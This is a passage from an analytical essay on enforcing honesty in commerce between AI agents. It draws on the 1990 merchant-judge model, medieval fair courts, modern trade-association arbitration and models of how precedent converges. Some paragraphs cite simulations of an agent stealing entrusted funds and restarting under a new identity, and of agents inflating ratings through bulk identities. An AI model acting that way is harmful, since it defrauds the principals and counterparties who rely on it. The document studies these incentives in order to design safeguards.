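
Agents may also trade more often, which raises δ. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that software clients made more than 160 million payments through x402, a system for paying over the web, in the year before June 2026. But Theorem 3 depends on how much trade each loser can expect, which can be small for most traders even in a busy market. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. Among agents on the Base blockchain with direct payments that could be traced to them, the median agent had received $0.70 in total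 over about three months. The true figure may be higher, because the count leaves out payments through escrow and to shared wallets.

Stone's minimum filing fee is $1, which is more than the price of a 70-cent purchase. If a losing filer forfeits the whole fee and a winner gets the fee and the price back, a claim over that purchase is worth filing only if the chance of winning is above 59%. For the $250 hotel booking, which has a $25 fee, the chance only has to be above 9%. A cheat that keeps its thefts small could therefore go unpunished, even if the system works well for hotel bookings.

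The 1990 model also assumes that traders calculate their own advantage. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for agents that sell in marketplaces, instead treats the seller as a language model whose behaviour depends on its prompt. A penalty that would deter a rational cheat may therefore not deter such a seller. The marketplace also sees only noisy, biased complaints, whereas the judge in the 1990 model sees the truth. However, the agent's principal bears the loss and can rewrite the prompt or replace the agent, so judgments may still work through the principal, but more slowly than the 1990 model implies.

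### New names for old cheats

The judge's record is useful only if a trader can't escape it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change their names for free, as they often can online. A trader with a bad record can then come back under a new name.

This is fatal to the 1990 system as it stands, because the judge records only unpaid judgments. A newcomer and a merchant with thirty years of honest trade both have clean records, and the strategy treats them alike. Suppose a new identity costs K. A loser can then pay f(J) and keep its name, or pay K and start again with nothing owed. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the condition in Theorem 3 becomes:

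min[K, (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)] ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The cost of a new identity, K, must therefore be at least the extra amount a trader earns by cheating. In the example, honest trade earns $25 and cheating earns $50, so K must be at least $25. If K is close to zero, no judgment works, no matter how often the traders trade.

Identities for agents are easy to create in bulk. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. On one of them, Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48% of all identities, and the largest created 182. Zhang and colleagues put the number registered on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October. Most of these identities are not intended for cheating. Many are unused placeholders, and some platforms register identities for their users. But when identities are this easy to create, a record attached to one could be easy to abandon.

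Ratings do not solve the problem, because anyone with spare identities can manufacture praise. In the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, a single top rating, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 to submit, could lift the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated, because groups of them had received their first funds from the same account. A judge's list of unpaid judgments is harder to inflate, since only the judge can write on it and it contains no praise.

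Friedman and Resnick show that traders can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment at first. A cheat who changes names is then treated as a newcomer again. In their model, established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it. If 10% of players are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. They prove that no arrangement can do much better when players can change names freely, the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers also get the worse treatment, and they would include every small business sending out its first agent.

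An entry fee raises K directly, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest traders with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market. A trusted body checks the applicant's identity and signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. The trader stays anonymous but can't start again under a new identifier. For agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because one firm can run thousands of agents. For ratings, Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend capping the influence of each principal instead of each blockchain address.

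A long record doesn't guarantee honesty either, because a trusted agent has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or take the money entrusted to it and restart under a worse reputation. In the paper's simulations, the agent earns 6% on the money it handles and can steal 70% of it. When reputations change slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, the paper's formula implies that a better reputation makes theft more tempting if the agent's discount factor δ is below about 0.91, because taking 70% now is worth more than earning 6% in every future round.

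A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats reduces the gain from cheating. With the same figures, a deposit of 59% of the money the agent handles would make theft no more profitable than one round of honest work, ignoring the costs of tying up the deposit and of doing the work well.

Zhang and colleagues' design limits the damage from cheats without trying to identify them. Agents extend each other fixed amounts of trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects buyer and seller. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 to a group of cheats, they can have at most 20 at risk with that group, whether it has four identities or 10,000. Approving a typical payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is trivial for a hotel room but not for a purchase of a few cents. The buyer's feedback, not a judge, determines whether the trust is restored or used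 up, so a dishonest buyer can harm an honest seller, though the design limits how much.

### Holding the money

With escrow, the loser can't refuse to pay. In Stone's version of the Portland case, the business gets $175 back whether or not the hotel agrees with the arbitrators.

Escrow removes the left-hand inequality in Theorem 3. The judgment must still outweigh the gain from cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but the loser no longer has to be willing to pay it. Escrow therefore works even if the seller will never trade again. Changing names doesn't help a cheat either, because the money stays in escrow.

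Escrow ties up money in every deal, including honest ones. Stone sets a hold of 7 days for deals up to $1,000 and 21 days for larger ones. At 10% annual interest, holding $250 for 7 days costs about 48 cents. Escrow also covers only the money held. If the business had to book a $400 room in Oregon at the last minute, the arbitrators could not take the extra cost out of a $250 deposit. Recovering it would again depend on the hotel's willingness to pay or on a court.

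More important for capture, escrow removes a limit on the judge. When payment is voluntary, a judge who orders too much gets nothing because the loser walks away. Escrow shifts power to whoever can release the money, because the loser can walk away only after it is gone.

Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed blockchain standard for escrow between agents and their clients. An evaluator, which may be a single person or program, decides whether a job is complete, and the escrow then pays the provider or refunds the client. A provider that had done nothing could offer the evaluator any part of the price to approve the work.

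Escrowed money can also become concentrated in one place. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, another system for hiring agents, clients pay into one shared escrow contract, which is a program on a blockchain. The contract pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator, or refunds the client if the job fails or expires. Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base that cited this kind of traceable payment, and 668 of the payments had gone to that contract. The contract is a proxy, a type that usually lets an administrator replace the code behind it, so whoever has that power could change the terms for every job at once.

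Defaults matter as much as rulings, because most deals will never reach an arbitrator. Under the sample order in Stone's draft, the seller gets the money if the buyer says nothing for 72 hours, and the draft expects such defaults to settle most deals. If a business's agent books a room in the wrong place on Monday and the business doesn't notice until Friday, the hotel may already have been paid. If silence returned the money to the buyer instead, hotels would have to chase buyers for approval. Whoever sets the default therefore decides which side loses out when the buyer doesn't respond.

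### One judge and no precedent

The 1990 model has one judge with one list. It doesn't fully account for trade outside a single centre, which the paper counts as a weakness. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and go back to Champagne with a clean record there. Agents that trade in several markets could do the same unless the markets share their records. Present-day ratings may not carry over between markets either. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both Base and BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain, and found no correlation between an agent's scores on the two. The model also leaves out competition between judges, which would change what a dissatisfied trader could do.

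The model has no precedent because every trade in it is either honest or a cheat, and the judge can always tell which. The Portland case is different because the dispute is about what the order meant. A threat to make cheats pay can't guide a hotel that doesn't know whether accepting a vague order counts as cheating. The hotel could learn this from precedent, but only if later arbitrators followed it.

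Inconsistent rulings would also weaken deterrence. Suppose an AI arbitrator orders a deserved refund in only 80 runs out of 100. A cheat then pays only 80% of the time, so the judgment must be 25% larger to deter cheating. In the example with α = 2, the payer's cost rises from 1 to 1.25, and δ must be at least 0.71 instead of 0.67 for losers to pay. Mistaken rulings against honest traders do further harm because they reduce the value of future trade, which losers pay judgments to keep.

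In the model, the judge controls access to future trade, so losers pay even when the ruling is wrong. If a hotel expects $10,000 of future profit from a marketplace, it will pay a wrong $175 judgment as readily as a correct one. A forum could favour one side for a long time before the other stopped paying, so a high rate of payment is poor evidence that its rulings are fair.

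## What merchant courts and trade associations did in practice

The setting of the 1990 model comes from a familiar account of medieval trade, in which merchants made their own commercial law, judged their own disputes and shunned anyone who defied a ruling. Most historians who have studied the court records reject this account, which implies that private justice once governed long-distance trade across Europe without help from a state. Modern trade associations for diamonds, grain and cotton offer better evidence that private judging can work, though only in certain kinds of trade.

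### The case for a merchants' law

Benson's *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market* (2010) describes the "law merchant" as customary law that merchants produced, judged and enforced themselves, and that governed nearly all European trade by the end of the eleventh century. No ruler's courts covered all the trade routes. In Benson's account, two traders who wanted a better arrangement wrote it into their contract, others who saw it work copied it, and eventually everyone expected it. Benson's *Law Merchant*, an undated essay, adds that the merchants who judged disputes at fairs and markets knew the trade and ruled quickly, before everyone left for the next fair. A trader known for breaking the rules would have found no partners.

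Benson draws on the legal scholars Harold Berman and Leon Trakman. Berman held that merchants' rights became "more objective and less arbitrary" between 1000 and 1200. Trakman argued that merchants could govern their own affairs through good faith and reciprocity, according to a summary of his work, *Spontaneous Order & the Law Merchant*.

The best evidence for this view is how much merchants traded on credit. Notaries' records from Genoa show that a yearly cycle of six fairs in Champagne was well established by 1180. Cloth went on sale before spices, so merchants who brought spices bought cloth with a promise to pay later in the fair. Strangers would not have traded this way unless most people kept their promises. But the records don't show what made merchants pay, and it could have been a public court.

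Even in Benson's version, the law merchant was not a system of precedent. A ruling applied only to the two parties, and it influenced later cases only if other traders chose to adopt the rule. If the Portland case had come up at such a fair, the next innkeeper could have ignored the result.

Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates three claims that supporters of the thesis often treat as one: that merchants' law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal systems, and that it came from custom. Berman argued more mildly that customs differed in detail but had a "universal character." Dyble objects that this treats a centuries-long process, in which merchants' practices slowly produced new legal principles, as a body of law that existed at one time. Archival research has found almost no evidence of a universal customary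 law. In the Middle Ages the term *lex mercatoria* appears only in England, where it nearly always refers to special procedures for merchants, not to rules about who owes what.

### Public courts at the Champagne fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), tested the account against the fairs on which the 1990 model is based. They examined charters, town accounts, officials' letters and records of appeals, many already published by earlier historians, and found no private judges.

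The count of Champagne ran four levels of courts, from village mayors up to a high court that heard appeals. By the 1170s he had appointed fair-wardens, whom the 1990 paper wrongly described as private judges. By the 1260s the wardens could seize goods, fine traders and jail them. Two religious houses ran courts during parts of certain fairs, and three of the four fair towns had mayors' courts at various times. Losers could appeal from the wardens to the count's high court and, after Champagne passed to the French king in 1285, to the Parlement de Paris. A Genoese merchant appealed in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian.

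Foreign merchants often had a choice of court. At Provins, a charter of 1252 put them under the count's officials but let them go to the mayor if they preferred, and the two courts sat next to each other. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so mayors wanted the cases. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition encouraged impartial judgments, and they point out that foreign merchants chose to use the town courts. However, the claimant usually chooses where to sue, so a court could also have attracted cases by favouring claimants.

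Exclusion from the fairs did play a part after about 1260, but public officials imposed it. If a debtor had gone home, the wardens wrote to the authorities there and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities. In 1299–1300, for example, London's mayor decided that a Florentine merchant in the city owed nothing on a disputed fair debt. The wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, whose court had refused to help, rather than those of Florence.

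The bans worked slowly and unreliably. London's authorities stalled the wardens for seven years, and Florence's stalled them for four. In 1302 the bishop of Paris paid some Italian firms a modest sum to cancel a ban on his subjects. The fairs had flourished for eighty years before 1260, and Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that anyone in that period used a ban to enforce an ordinary trade debt.

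This history undermines the 1990 paper's account of the institutions more than its account of the incentives. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts before 1260 because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away from Champagne and losing the best market in Europe. On this account, the prospect of future trade made merchants pay, as in the model, but a defaulter lost that trade because a public court could jail him if he returned.

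The fairs also show how a forum can lose its neutrality. The counts made money from the fairs but did not compete with the merchants, so they had little reason to favour one group over another. The French kings had other priorities, and they arrested Italian merchants and made them pay for their release, fought a war with Flanders that cut off Flemish traders, and banned exports of wool and cloth in 1303. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs rose from 5,800 livres in about 1275 to 8,383 in 1296, perhaps partly because of new taxes, then fell to 3,320 in 1298–9. The courts kept working throughout. A marketplace for agents could lose its neutrality in a similar way if its operator began selling there itself, or if a new owner used it to favour another business.

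### One fair's court rolls

*The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002) uses a narrower but more detailed record. Clerks at St Ives, an English fair that drew traders from as far away as Italy, wrote down the cases that came before its court. Fourteen of their annual rolls survive from between 1270 and 1324.

The court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair under a royal grant of 1110. He or his representatives appointed its officers, and he kept the fines. His men seized the goods of absent defendants and took other defendants to jail. Merchants helped decide cases, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts, so the merchants' role was not a special right of self-government. In a later essay, *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012), Sachs notes that these merchants often sued in local courts that heard all kinds of cases and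 followed formal procedures.

A case from 1293 shows how the court applied its rules. A man acting for a London cloth merchant sued William Martin for £11. Martin first argued that the man had no right to represent the merchant. Two days later he produced a document, supposedly from the merchant, confirming that Martin had paid the debt. The other side called it a forgery and asked for a jury to investigate. Martin replied that nobody may challenge another person's deed. The court agreed, let Martin go and fined the claimant.

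Sachs thinks the document was almost certainly forged, because the merchant lived sixty miles away and Martin would have produced a genuine receipt at the first hearing if he had had one. If so, Martin must have been confident that the court would apply the rule. The law at St Ives was therefore predictable enough, at least on this point, for a forger to benefit from it.

The rolls sometimes mention the "law merchant," but Sachs concludes that at St Ives this meant a mixture of local custom and ideas of fair dealing. Nothing in them suggests that the people in court thought they were applying a law shared with other fairs. Sachs's *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), an article based on the same research, reports that commercial customs and laws differed significantly between English towns and fairs. Where they were similar, Sachs thinks each place may have reached the same answer separately.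 St Ives was only one fair, but no other English fair of the time left comparable court records, so the absence of a wider law there is strong evidence against one that existed everywhere.

### Customs that did not travel

In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, Kadens (2004) examines merchants' customs and how courts applied them, and argues that the customs worked within a framework of public police power and might have failed without it. In passages that Benson quotes, Kadens also describes a layer of customs that was similar across Europe, with local customs beneath it. An Italian who bought wool in England followed English custom, and merchants wrote books on trade that explained which rules to follow in each place.

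Benson treats this as support for a common law, because one principle of that law was that traders should follow local rules. But that principle makes the law uniform only in a formal sense. If one town puts the loss from a vague order on the buyer and another puts it on the seller, following the local rule leads to opposite results.

Local variation was also hard to remove. Dyble explains that historians argue people usually defined a custom after the fact, in terms specific to one place. In an abstract quoted by Legal History Blog (2016), Kadens calls custom in its natural state fluid and uncertain, and argues that jurists have failed for nearly 900 years to make it work like law.

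Merchants coped with differences in local rules by hiring people who knew them. Benson mentions consuls who travelled with groups of traders and representatives who stayed at the fairs for long periods. Software agents could learn the rules far more cheaply by looking them up before placing an order. Marketplaces would not need to share one law as long as agents could read each marketplace's rules.

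If medieval merchants had anything in common, it was a preference for quick procedures. Stone's protocol likewise standardises procedure but leaves arbitrators to decide who should bear the loss.

### When communities work and when courts do

*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models when traders can rely on reputation and when they need a court. It places traders around a circle, and the distance between two traders represents how much they differ in location, knowledge or trade. Close neighbours are more likely to meet and to hear how the other has behaved. No pair meets twice, so a victim can punish a cheat only by telling others or by suing.

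A community punishes a cheat when the cheat's next partner has heard about the cheating and refuses to trade. The most a cheat can lose this way is future trade, so the threat works best for deals of fairly low value. A court can take a cheat's money, but suing is expensive and courts make mistakes. Victims of small thefts therefore won't sue, and courts work best for larger deals. There may be deals of intermediate value that neither can protect.

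Having both courts and reputation can help, for example when a court often makes mistakes but the threat of a bad reputation still deters cheating. But courts also weaken a community's ability to punish cheaters by refusing to trade with them. Suppose a seller has cheated someone out of $20, and a buyer who knows this is considering a $5,000 order from the same seller. The buyer would refuse if there were no court, but can order safely when the seller would face a lawsuit for cheating on the larger order, so the seller loses nothing for having stolen the $20.

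Escrow could have the same effect among agents. If a buyer's money is safe until the goods arrive, the buyer has less reason to avoid a seller with a bad record. A marketplace that offers escrow only on larger deals might therefore have more cheating on small ones.

Masten and Prüfer use the model to explain why state courts replaced merchant courts. As ships improved, long-distance trade became safer and more valuable, and the best deals were increasingly between merchants who knew little about each other, which is where courts work best. Unlike Edwards and Ogilvie, they accept that merchant courts existed and depended on community pressure more than state courts did. But they found "surprisingly thin" evidence that the threat of ostracism made merchants obey rulings. They suggest ostracism may have worked so well that nobody risked it. This is possible but hard to test, because a lack of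 recorded cases would fit that explanation whether or not the threat was real.

### Exclusion without a judge

The best-known evidence of merchants excluding cheats comes from the letters of the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of these letters survived in a Cairo synagogue's store of discarded papers. A merchant could not easily watch a representative selling his goods in a distant port. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribis solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members would never hire anyone who had cheated another member. In letters from 1055, which Benson retells from Greif's later work, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with a man in Jerusalem after hearing that he had embezzled a trader's money.

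Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, replied that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce their agreements. They accepted that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which helped informally. Greif answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, arguing that the examples of court use came mainly from compulsory procedures for settling dead traders' estates, which reveal little about how living traders enforced their deals. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, maintained that a shared reputation mattered most among the Maghribis, while merchants in Genoa relied more on courts and on their own experience of each partner.

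Both sides therefore accept that a trader could lose business because of a bad reputation. They disagree about whether the Maghribis punished cheats as a group. The letters also show a weakness in this kind of enforcement. The merchants in Sicily acted on an accusation before anyone had ruled on it. Accusations travel fast, but the accused may have no chance to answer them. A marketplace that suspends agents after complaints would have the same problem.

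### Diamonds, grain and cotton

Modern trade associations also exclude cheats, but they hold a hearing first. The law professor Lisa Bernstein studied American associations in the diamond trade (*Opting Out of the Legal System*, 1992), the grain trade (*Merchant Law in a Merchant Court*, 1996) and the cotton trade (*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, 2001). These associations are the closest precedents for private case law among traders, although only some of their tribunals produce rulings that later traders can read.

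| | Diamonds | Grain | Cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Dealers elected by club members | People from the grain trade | Cotton merchants, or a joint board of merchants and mills |
| Written reasons | None | Yes, and published | Yes, from the joint board |
| Role of past rulings | Little, since nobody can read them | Guidance, after the contract and the trade rules | Guidance, after the contract and the trade rules |
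| If a loser won't pay | Public notice and loss of membership | Suspension or expulsion, which members hear about | Loss of membership and reputation |
| Outsiders | Mostly by consent | By consent or under a contract | Mainly covers merchants and mills, not farmers |

A dealer who joins the New York Diamond Dealers Club agrees to bring disputes with other members to the club instead of a court. The arbitrators are also dealers, and they decide mainly by trade custom. They give no written reasons, and the club keeps the outcome secret as long as the loser pays. If the loser refuses, the club posts a notice where members trade and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Since dealers often hand over valuable stones on trust, such a notice can end a career. When Bernstein studied the trade, many dealers also had family or religious ties, so a defaulter could lose standing in those communities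 as well as in the trade. A newcomer without such ties would find it harder to win the same trust.

The secrecy protects dealers' reputations, but it prevents anyone outside the club from checking whether similar disputes end the same way. A dealer can't cite an earlier ruling and may not know that one exists. Stone's precedent store also omits the reasons for rulings, but it would at least show who won.

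The National Grain and Feed Association does more to make its rulings predictable. It has detailed written trade rules, and its arbitrators publish their reasons. Bernstein found that they follow the words of the contract first, then the trade rules, and turn to custom only when neither settles the matter. They do this even when the two firms had been treating each other more generously than the contract required.

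If a buyer has accepted several grain shipments two days late without complaining, a court might decide that the buyer had in effect agreed to a looser deadline. The association's arbitrators would normally enforce the written date. Bernstein argues that traders want this because it lets them be flexible while a relationship is going well and still keep their contractual rights if it ends. It also makes it easier to treat similar cases alike, since arbitrators don't have to work out how each pair of firms behaved in the past.

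In the Portland case, an arbitrator using this method would start with the order, find only the word "Portland," and look for a trade rule about missing states. Such a rule would make the case easy, but without one the arbitrator would have to rely on custom, which travel agents working for small businesses may not yet have. The grain system therefore gets much of its consistency from rules the association wrote in advance. It doesn't depend on published rulings alone, though they help traders understand the rules and reveal gaps in them.

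In the cotton trade, a joint board with members from the merchants' and the mills' associations hears disputes between the two groups. Neither buyers nor sellers supply all the judges, which makes it harder for either side to capture the board. This arrangement depends on both sides being organised. Hotel chains could easily send someone to sit on a joint board with buyers, but small businesses that book a few rooms a year have no obvious body to represent them.

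Bernstein's studies show in detail how these tribunals work and why traders keep using them. They are weaker evidence that the rulings are fair, because traders who disliked a system might have left it or never joined, and a tribunal can suit its regular users while treating outsiders badly. A direct test of consistency would also require submitting matched disputes to different panels, which Bernstein did not do.

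### Which of the conditions hold among AI agents

All three associations have limited membership. The diamond club had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it, few enough for a notice on the wall to reach most of the people who needed to see it. Agents are far more numerous, and even a marketplace that admitted their principals instead would have many more members than a club.

Members of these associations also deal with each other repeatedly, and many of them both buy and sell. A grain merchant who sells this week may buy next week, so a rule that favours sellers will help the merchant in some cases and hurt in others. Merchants therefore have a reason to want fair rules. In hotel bookings, by contrast, the chain is always the seller and the small business always the buyer, so each knows in advance which rule it would prefer. Agents make trading faster, but they do not change which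 side of the deal their principals are on.

Grain and cotton are also unusually easy to describe. Official standards define their grades, so an inspection can settle many arguments about quality, and arbitrators see similar disputes often enough to develop established answers. Some of what agents buy is similarly easy to check. A firm can count hours of computing time or test whether a data service responded within a second. Other purchases depend on what the buyer had in mind. The Portland booking was one of these, and inspecting the room in Maine would not settle the dispute.

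Expulsion is an effective penalty only if a trader has few other places to trade and no easy way to return. Diamond exchanges achieve this by sharing the names of members who do not pay. Agents can switch marketplaces in seconds and may be able to return under new names, so expulsion from one marketplace is a weak penalty unless other marketplaces recognise it and apply it to the agent's principal.

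The last condition is that a court can enforce the tribunal's awards. The winner before a trade association's tribunal can usually ask a court to do this, so expulsion is not the only threat. American businesses that use agents could have the same protection if courts accept the awards. This protection matters more in a dispute over a large contract than in one over a hotel room.

Firms whose agents regularly buy and sell spare computing time among themselves could meet most of these conditions. The parties to the Portland case meet hardly any of them. They are unlikely to trade again, they never swap roles, their dispute is about what one of them meant, and neither would go to court over $250.

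## Why private rulings converge or fragment

The members who support the grain association's tribunal also use its published rulings, so they recoup some of the cost of good rulings. In most arbitration, two parties pay for a ruling and others can use the precedent for free. The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner argue in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) that, as a result, private judges will produce too few precedents. They also argue that judges who compete for business have little reason to follow each other's precedents.

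Suppose a clear, well-explained ruling in the Portland case would save 40 later buyers from each paying $25 to file a claim, for a total of $1,000. The business and the hotel won't pay for that benefit, because they only want to know who gets the $250. An arbitrator who spends an extra day working out a good general rule for vague place names earns nothing for it.

According to Landes and Posner, an arbitrator can lose money by giving careful reasons for a ruling. Rivals can copy the rule it sets out, and a clear rule prevents some disputes, so fewer people need an arbitrator. Public judges have less of this problem because taxpayers pay them whether or not their rulings prevent later disputes.

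### When reasons cost almost nothing

A language model can write pages of reasons in seconds, which removes one cause of the shortage. But an arbitrator also needs evidence to choose a good rule. For vague place names, it would need to know how often hotels could catch the mistake and what it would cost them to ask. Neither party to a $250 dispute has much reason to supply that evidence. Machine arbitrators may therefore explain a great many rulings without producing many well-considered rules.

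Landes and Posner's argument also depends on the difficulty of owning a precedent. A company that runs a forum can come close to owning one by keeping past rulings in a private database that only its own arbitrators can search. The American Arbitration Association has a similar collection, the confidential construction awards it used to train its AI Arbitrator. An operator with such a collection can offer more predictable rulings than a newcomer, so it has a commercial reason to build up precedents and to keep them private. The likely result is that rulings are consistent within each forum but rules differ between forums.

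Secrecy makes precedents less useful, however. A hotel that can't read the Portland ruling won't know to change its booking form. An operator could publish short statements of its rules and keep the facts and reasons private, but then outsiders couldn't check whether its arbitrators applied those rules consistently.

Whether clear rules hurt the operator depends on how it makes money. An arbitration service that charges for each claim loses fees when clear rules make disputes rarer. A marketplace that takes a commission on each booking earns more when its users spend their time trading instead of arguing, so it gains from clear rules even if it provides them for free.

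### Which disputes reach an arbitrator

Two papers from 1977 argue that bad rules tend to disappear even if judges don't try to find good ones. Both call a rule efficient if it minimizes the two sides' combined costs.

In *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, Paul Rubin starts from what each side would gain by changing a rule. Suppose a rule putting the loss on buyers costs them $100,000 a year, while a rule requiring hotels to ask "Oregon or Maine?" would cost hotels $20,000. Buyers would gain more from the change than hotels would lose, so buyers can afford to keep bringing cases until an arbitrator changes the rule, and hotels would spend less on changing it back.

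This works only if both sides expect many more disputes of the same kind. Rubin recognised that if only one side does, the rule will drift towards whatever suits that side, whether or not it is efficient. Hotel chains would be that side in disputes over bookings.

George Priest argues in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* that better rules tend to prevail even if neither side cares about future cases. Bad rules cause more and larger losses, so more disputes under them reach a judge. Suppose the rule against buyers produces 50 disputes a year and the better rule, that hotels must ask, produces 10. If arbitrators ignore the merits and reverse the current rule in one dispute out of ten, the rule against buyers will last about a fifth of a year on average before it is reversed, and the better rule will last about a year. The better rule will then be in force about five-sixths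 of the time, although it will never become permanent.

Priest's result depends on arbitrators not being biased against the efficient rule. If they were five times as willing to reverse the better rule as the worse one, each rule would be in force half the time. It also depends on people bringing claims. People might hardly ever challenge a bad rule about purchases smaller than the filing fee, so it might last for years.

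### Arbitrators who replace rules and arbitrators who refine them

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, assume that some judges favour one side and that judges find it costly to change a precedent, because they have to write more, persuade colleagues and risk criticism. Their example is a dog bite. The legal rule is a threshold between 0 and 1 for how aggressive a dog must be before its owner is liable. A judge who prefers the threshold A₂ will replace an existing threshold A₁ only if

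(A₁ − A₂)² ≥ 2k

where k is the cost to the judge of changing the rule. Judges therefore leave a rule alone if they dislike it only a little.

The same mathematics fits the Portland case if the threshold measures how vague an order must be before the buyer bears the loss. Suppose that arbitrators who favour buyers want 0.75, those who favour sellers want 0.25, and neutral ones want 0.5, which is also the efficient rule. If k is 0.2, nobody thinks a change is worthwhile, so the first arbitrator to rule sets the rule permanently. If k is 0.05, the two biased groups replace each other's rules but nobody replaces a neutral one, so the rule swings between 0.25 and 0.75 forever unless a neutral arbitrator ruled first. If k is 0.02, every arbitrator replaces any rule except its own group's.

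Machine arbitrators don't get tired or worry about criticism, so for them k could be close to zero unless the forum adds an obstacle, such as requiring a larger panel to replace a precedent. Stone's draft adds none. If the arbitrators in its pool disagreed about vague orders, the rule could change each time the random draw picked a new arbitrator.

Gennaioli and Shleifer also find a weakness in the 1977 arguments. If parties know which judges are biased, they may challenge a good rule because they expect a sympathetic judge, so frequent challenges no longer show that a rule is bad. Parties may find it easier to learn a machine's bias than a person's, since they can run test cases through the same model. Drawing arbitrators at random stops parties from choosing one, but a chain that knows a third of the pool favours it can keep bringing cases until it draws one of them.

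Most courts change the law less abruptly, by distinguishing earlier cases. The later judge keeps the old rule and adds an exception for a fact that the old rule ignored. In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer show that this improves the law on average, even when the judges are biased, as long as the new fact is relevant. An arbitrator who favours buyers might make the exception too generous, but a Portland rule that takes account of the convention centre in the order is still likely to be better than one based only on whether the order names a state.

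Exceptions based on irrelevant facts add no information and leave fewer precedents for each kind of dispute. Ten yes-or-no distinctions divide disputes into up to 1,024 kinds, most of which would have no earlier ruling.

Courts have not reliably converged in practice. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) traced 461 decisions by American state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. The rule limits when someone can sue outside a contract for a purely financial loss. The law did not settle, and it developed differently across states. This is only one rule, but it was a good candidate for convergence because construction disputes are common and the stakes are often large.

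### How a forum can settle on the wrong rule

Suppose arbitrators in one forum answer the Portland question one after another, and one of two possible rules is right. Each arbitrator forms a private view, which is right with probability p, and sees how earlier arbitrators ruled but not what they privately thought. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) survey models of this kind in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow earlier decisions whatever their own view.

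Let p be 0.7. The first arbitrator has no precedent and rules on its own view. If the second privately disagrees, the two views cancel out, and we assume it also rules on its own view. The rulings are then split 1–1, so the third arbitrator is in the same position as the first. If the second agrees, the first two rulings match. A third arbitrator who privately disagrees has two views against its one, so it follows the precedent. The fourth learns nothing from the third's ruling and also follows the precedent, as does every later arbitrator.

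The first two arbitrators are both right with probability p², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², or 0.09. Otherwise they split and the process starts again, which doesn't change the odds. The chance that the forum settles on the wrong rule is therefore

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.09 / 0.58

or about 16%. The forum settles after three or four rulings on average. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, an undecided arbitrator tosses a coin. This raises the chance of settling on the wrong rule to about 25%, because the second ruling then reveals less about the second arbitrator's view.

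An arbitrator working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and following precedent nearly halves that. But rulings made after the cascade starts add no information, so the settled rule remains about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent arbitrators, however many have since applied it.

| Chance that one arbitrator is right | Forum settles on the wrong rule | Majority of 25 independent arbitrators is wrong | Two separate forums settle on different rules |
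|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 15% | 43% |
| 70% | 16% | 2% | 26% |
| 80% | 6% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

A consistency test would not reveal that a forum had settled on a wrong rule. Without precedent, two arbitrators who are each right 70% of the time agree in 58% of cases. Once the forum has settled on a rule, they always agree, whether or not the rule is right.

Forums can fragment without bias or forum shopping, as the last column of the table shows. When p is 0.7, two forums with equally honest and capable arbitrators, each following its own precedents, would settle on different rules about a quarter of the time. Ten such forums would all settle on the same rule less than a fifth of the time.

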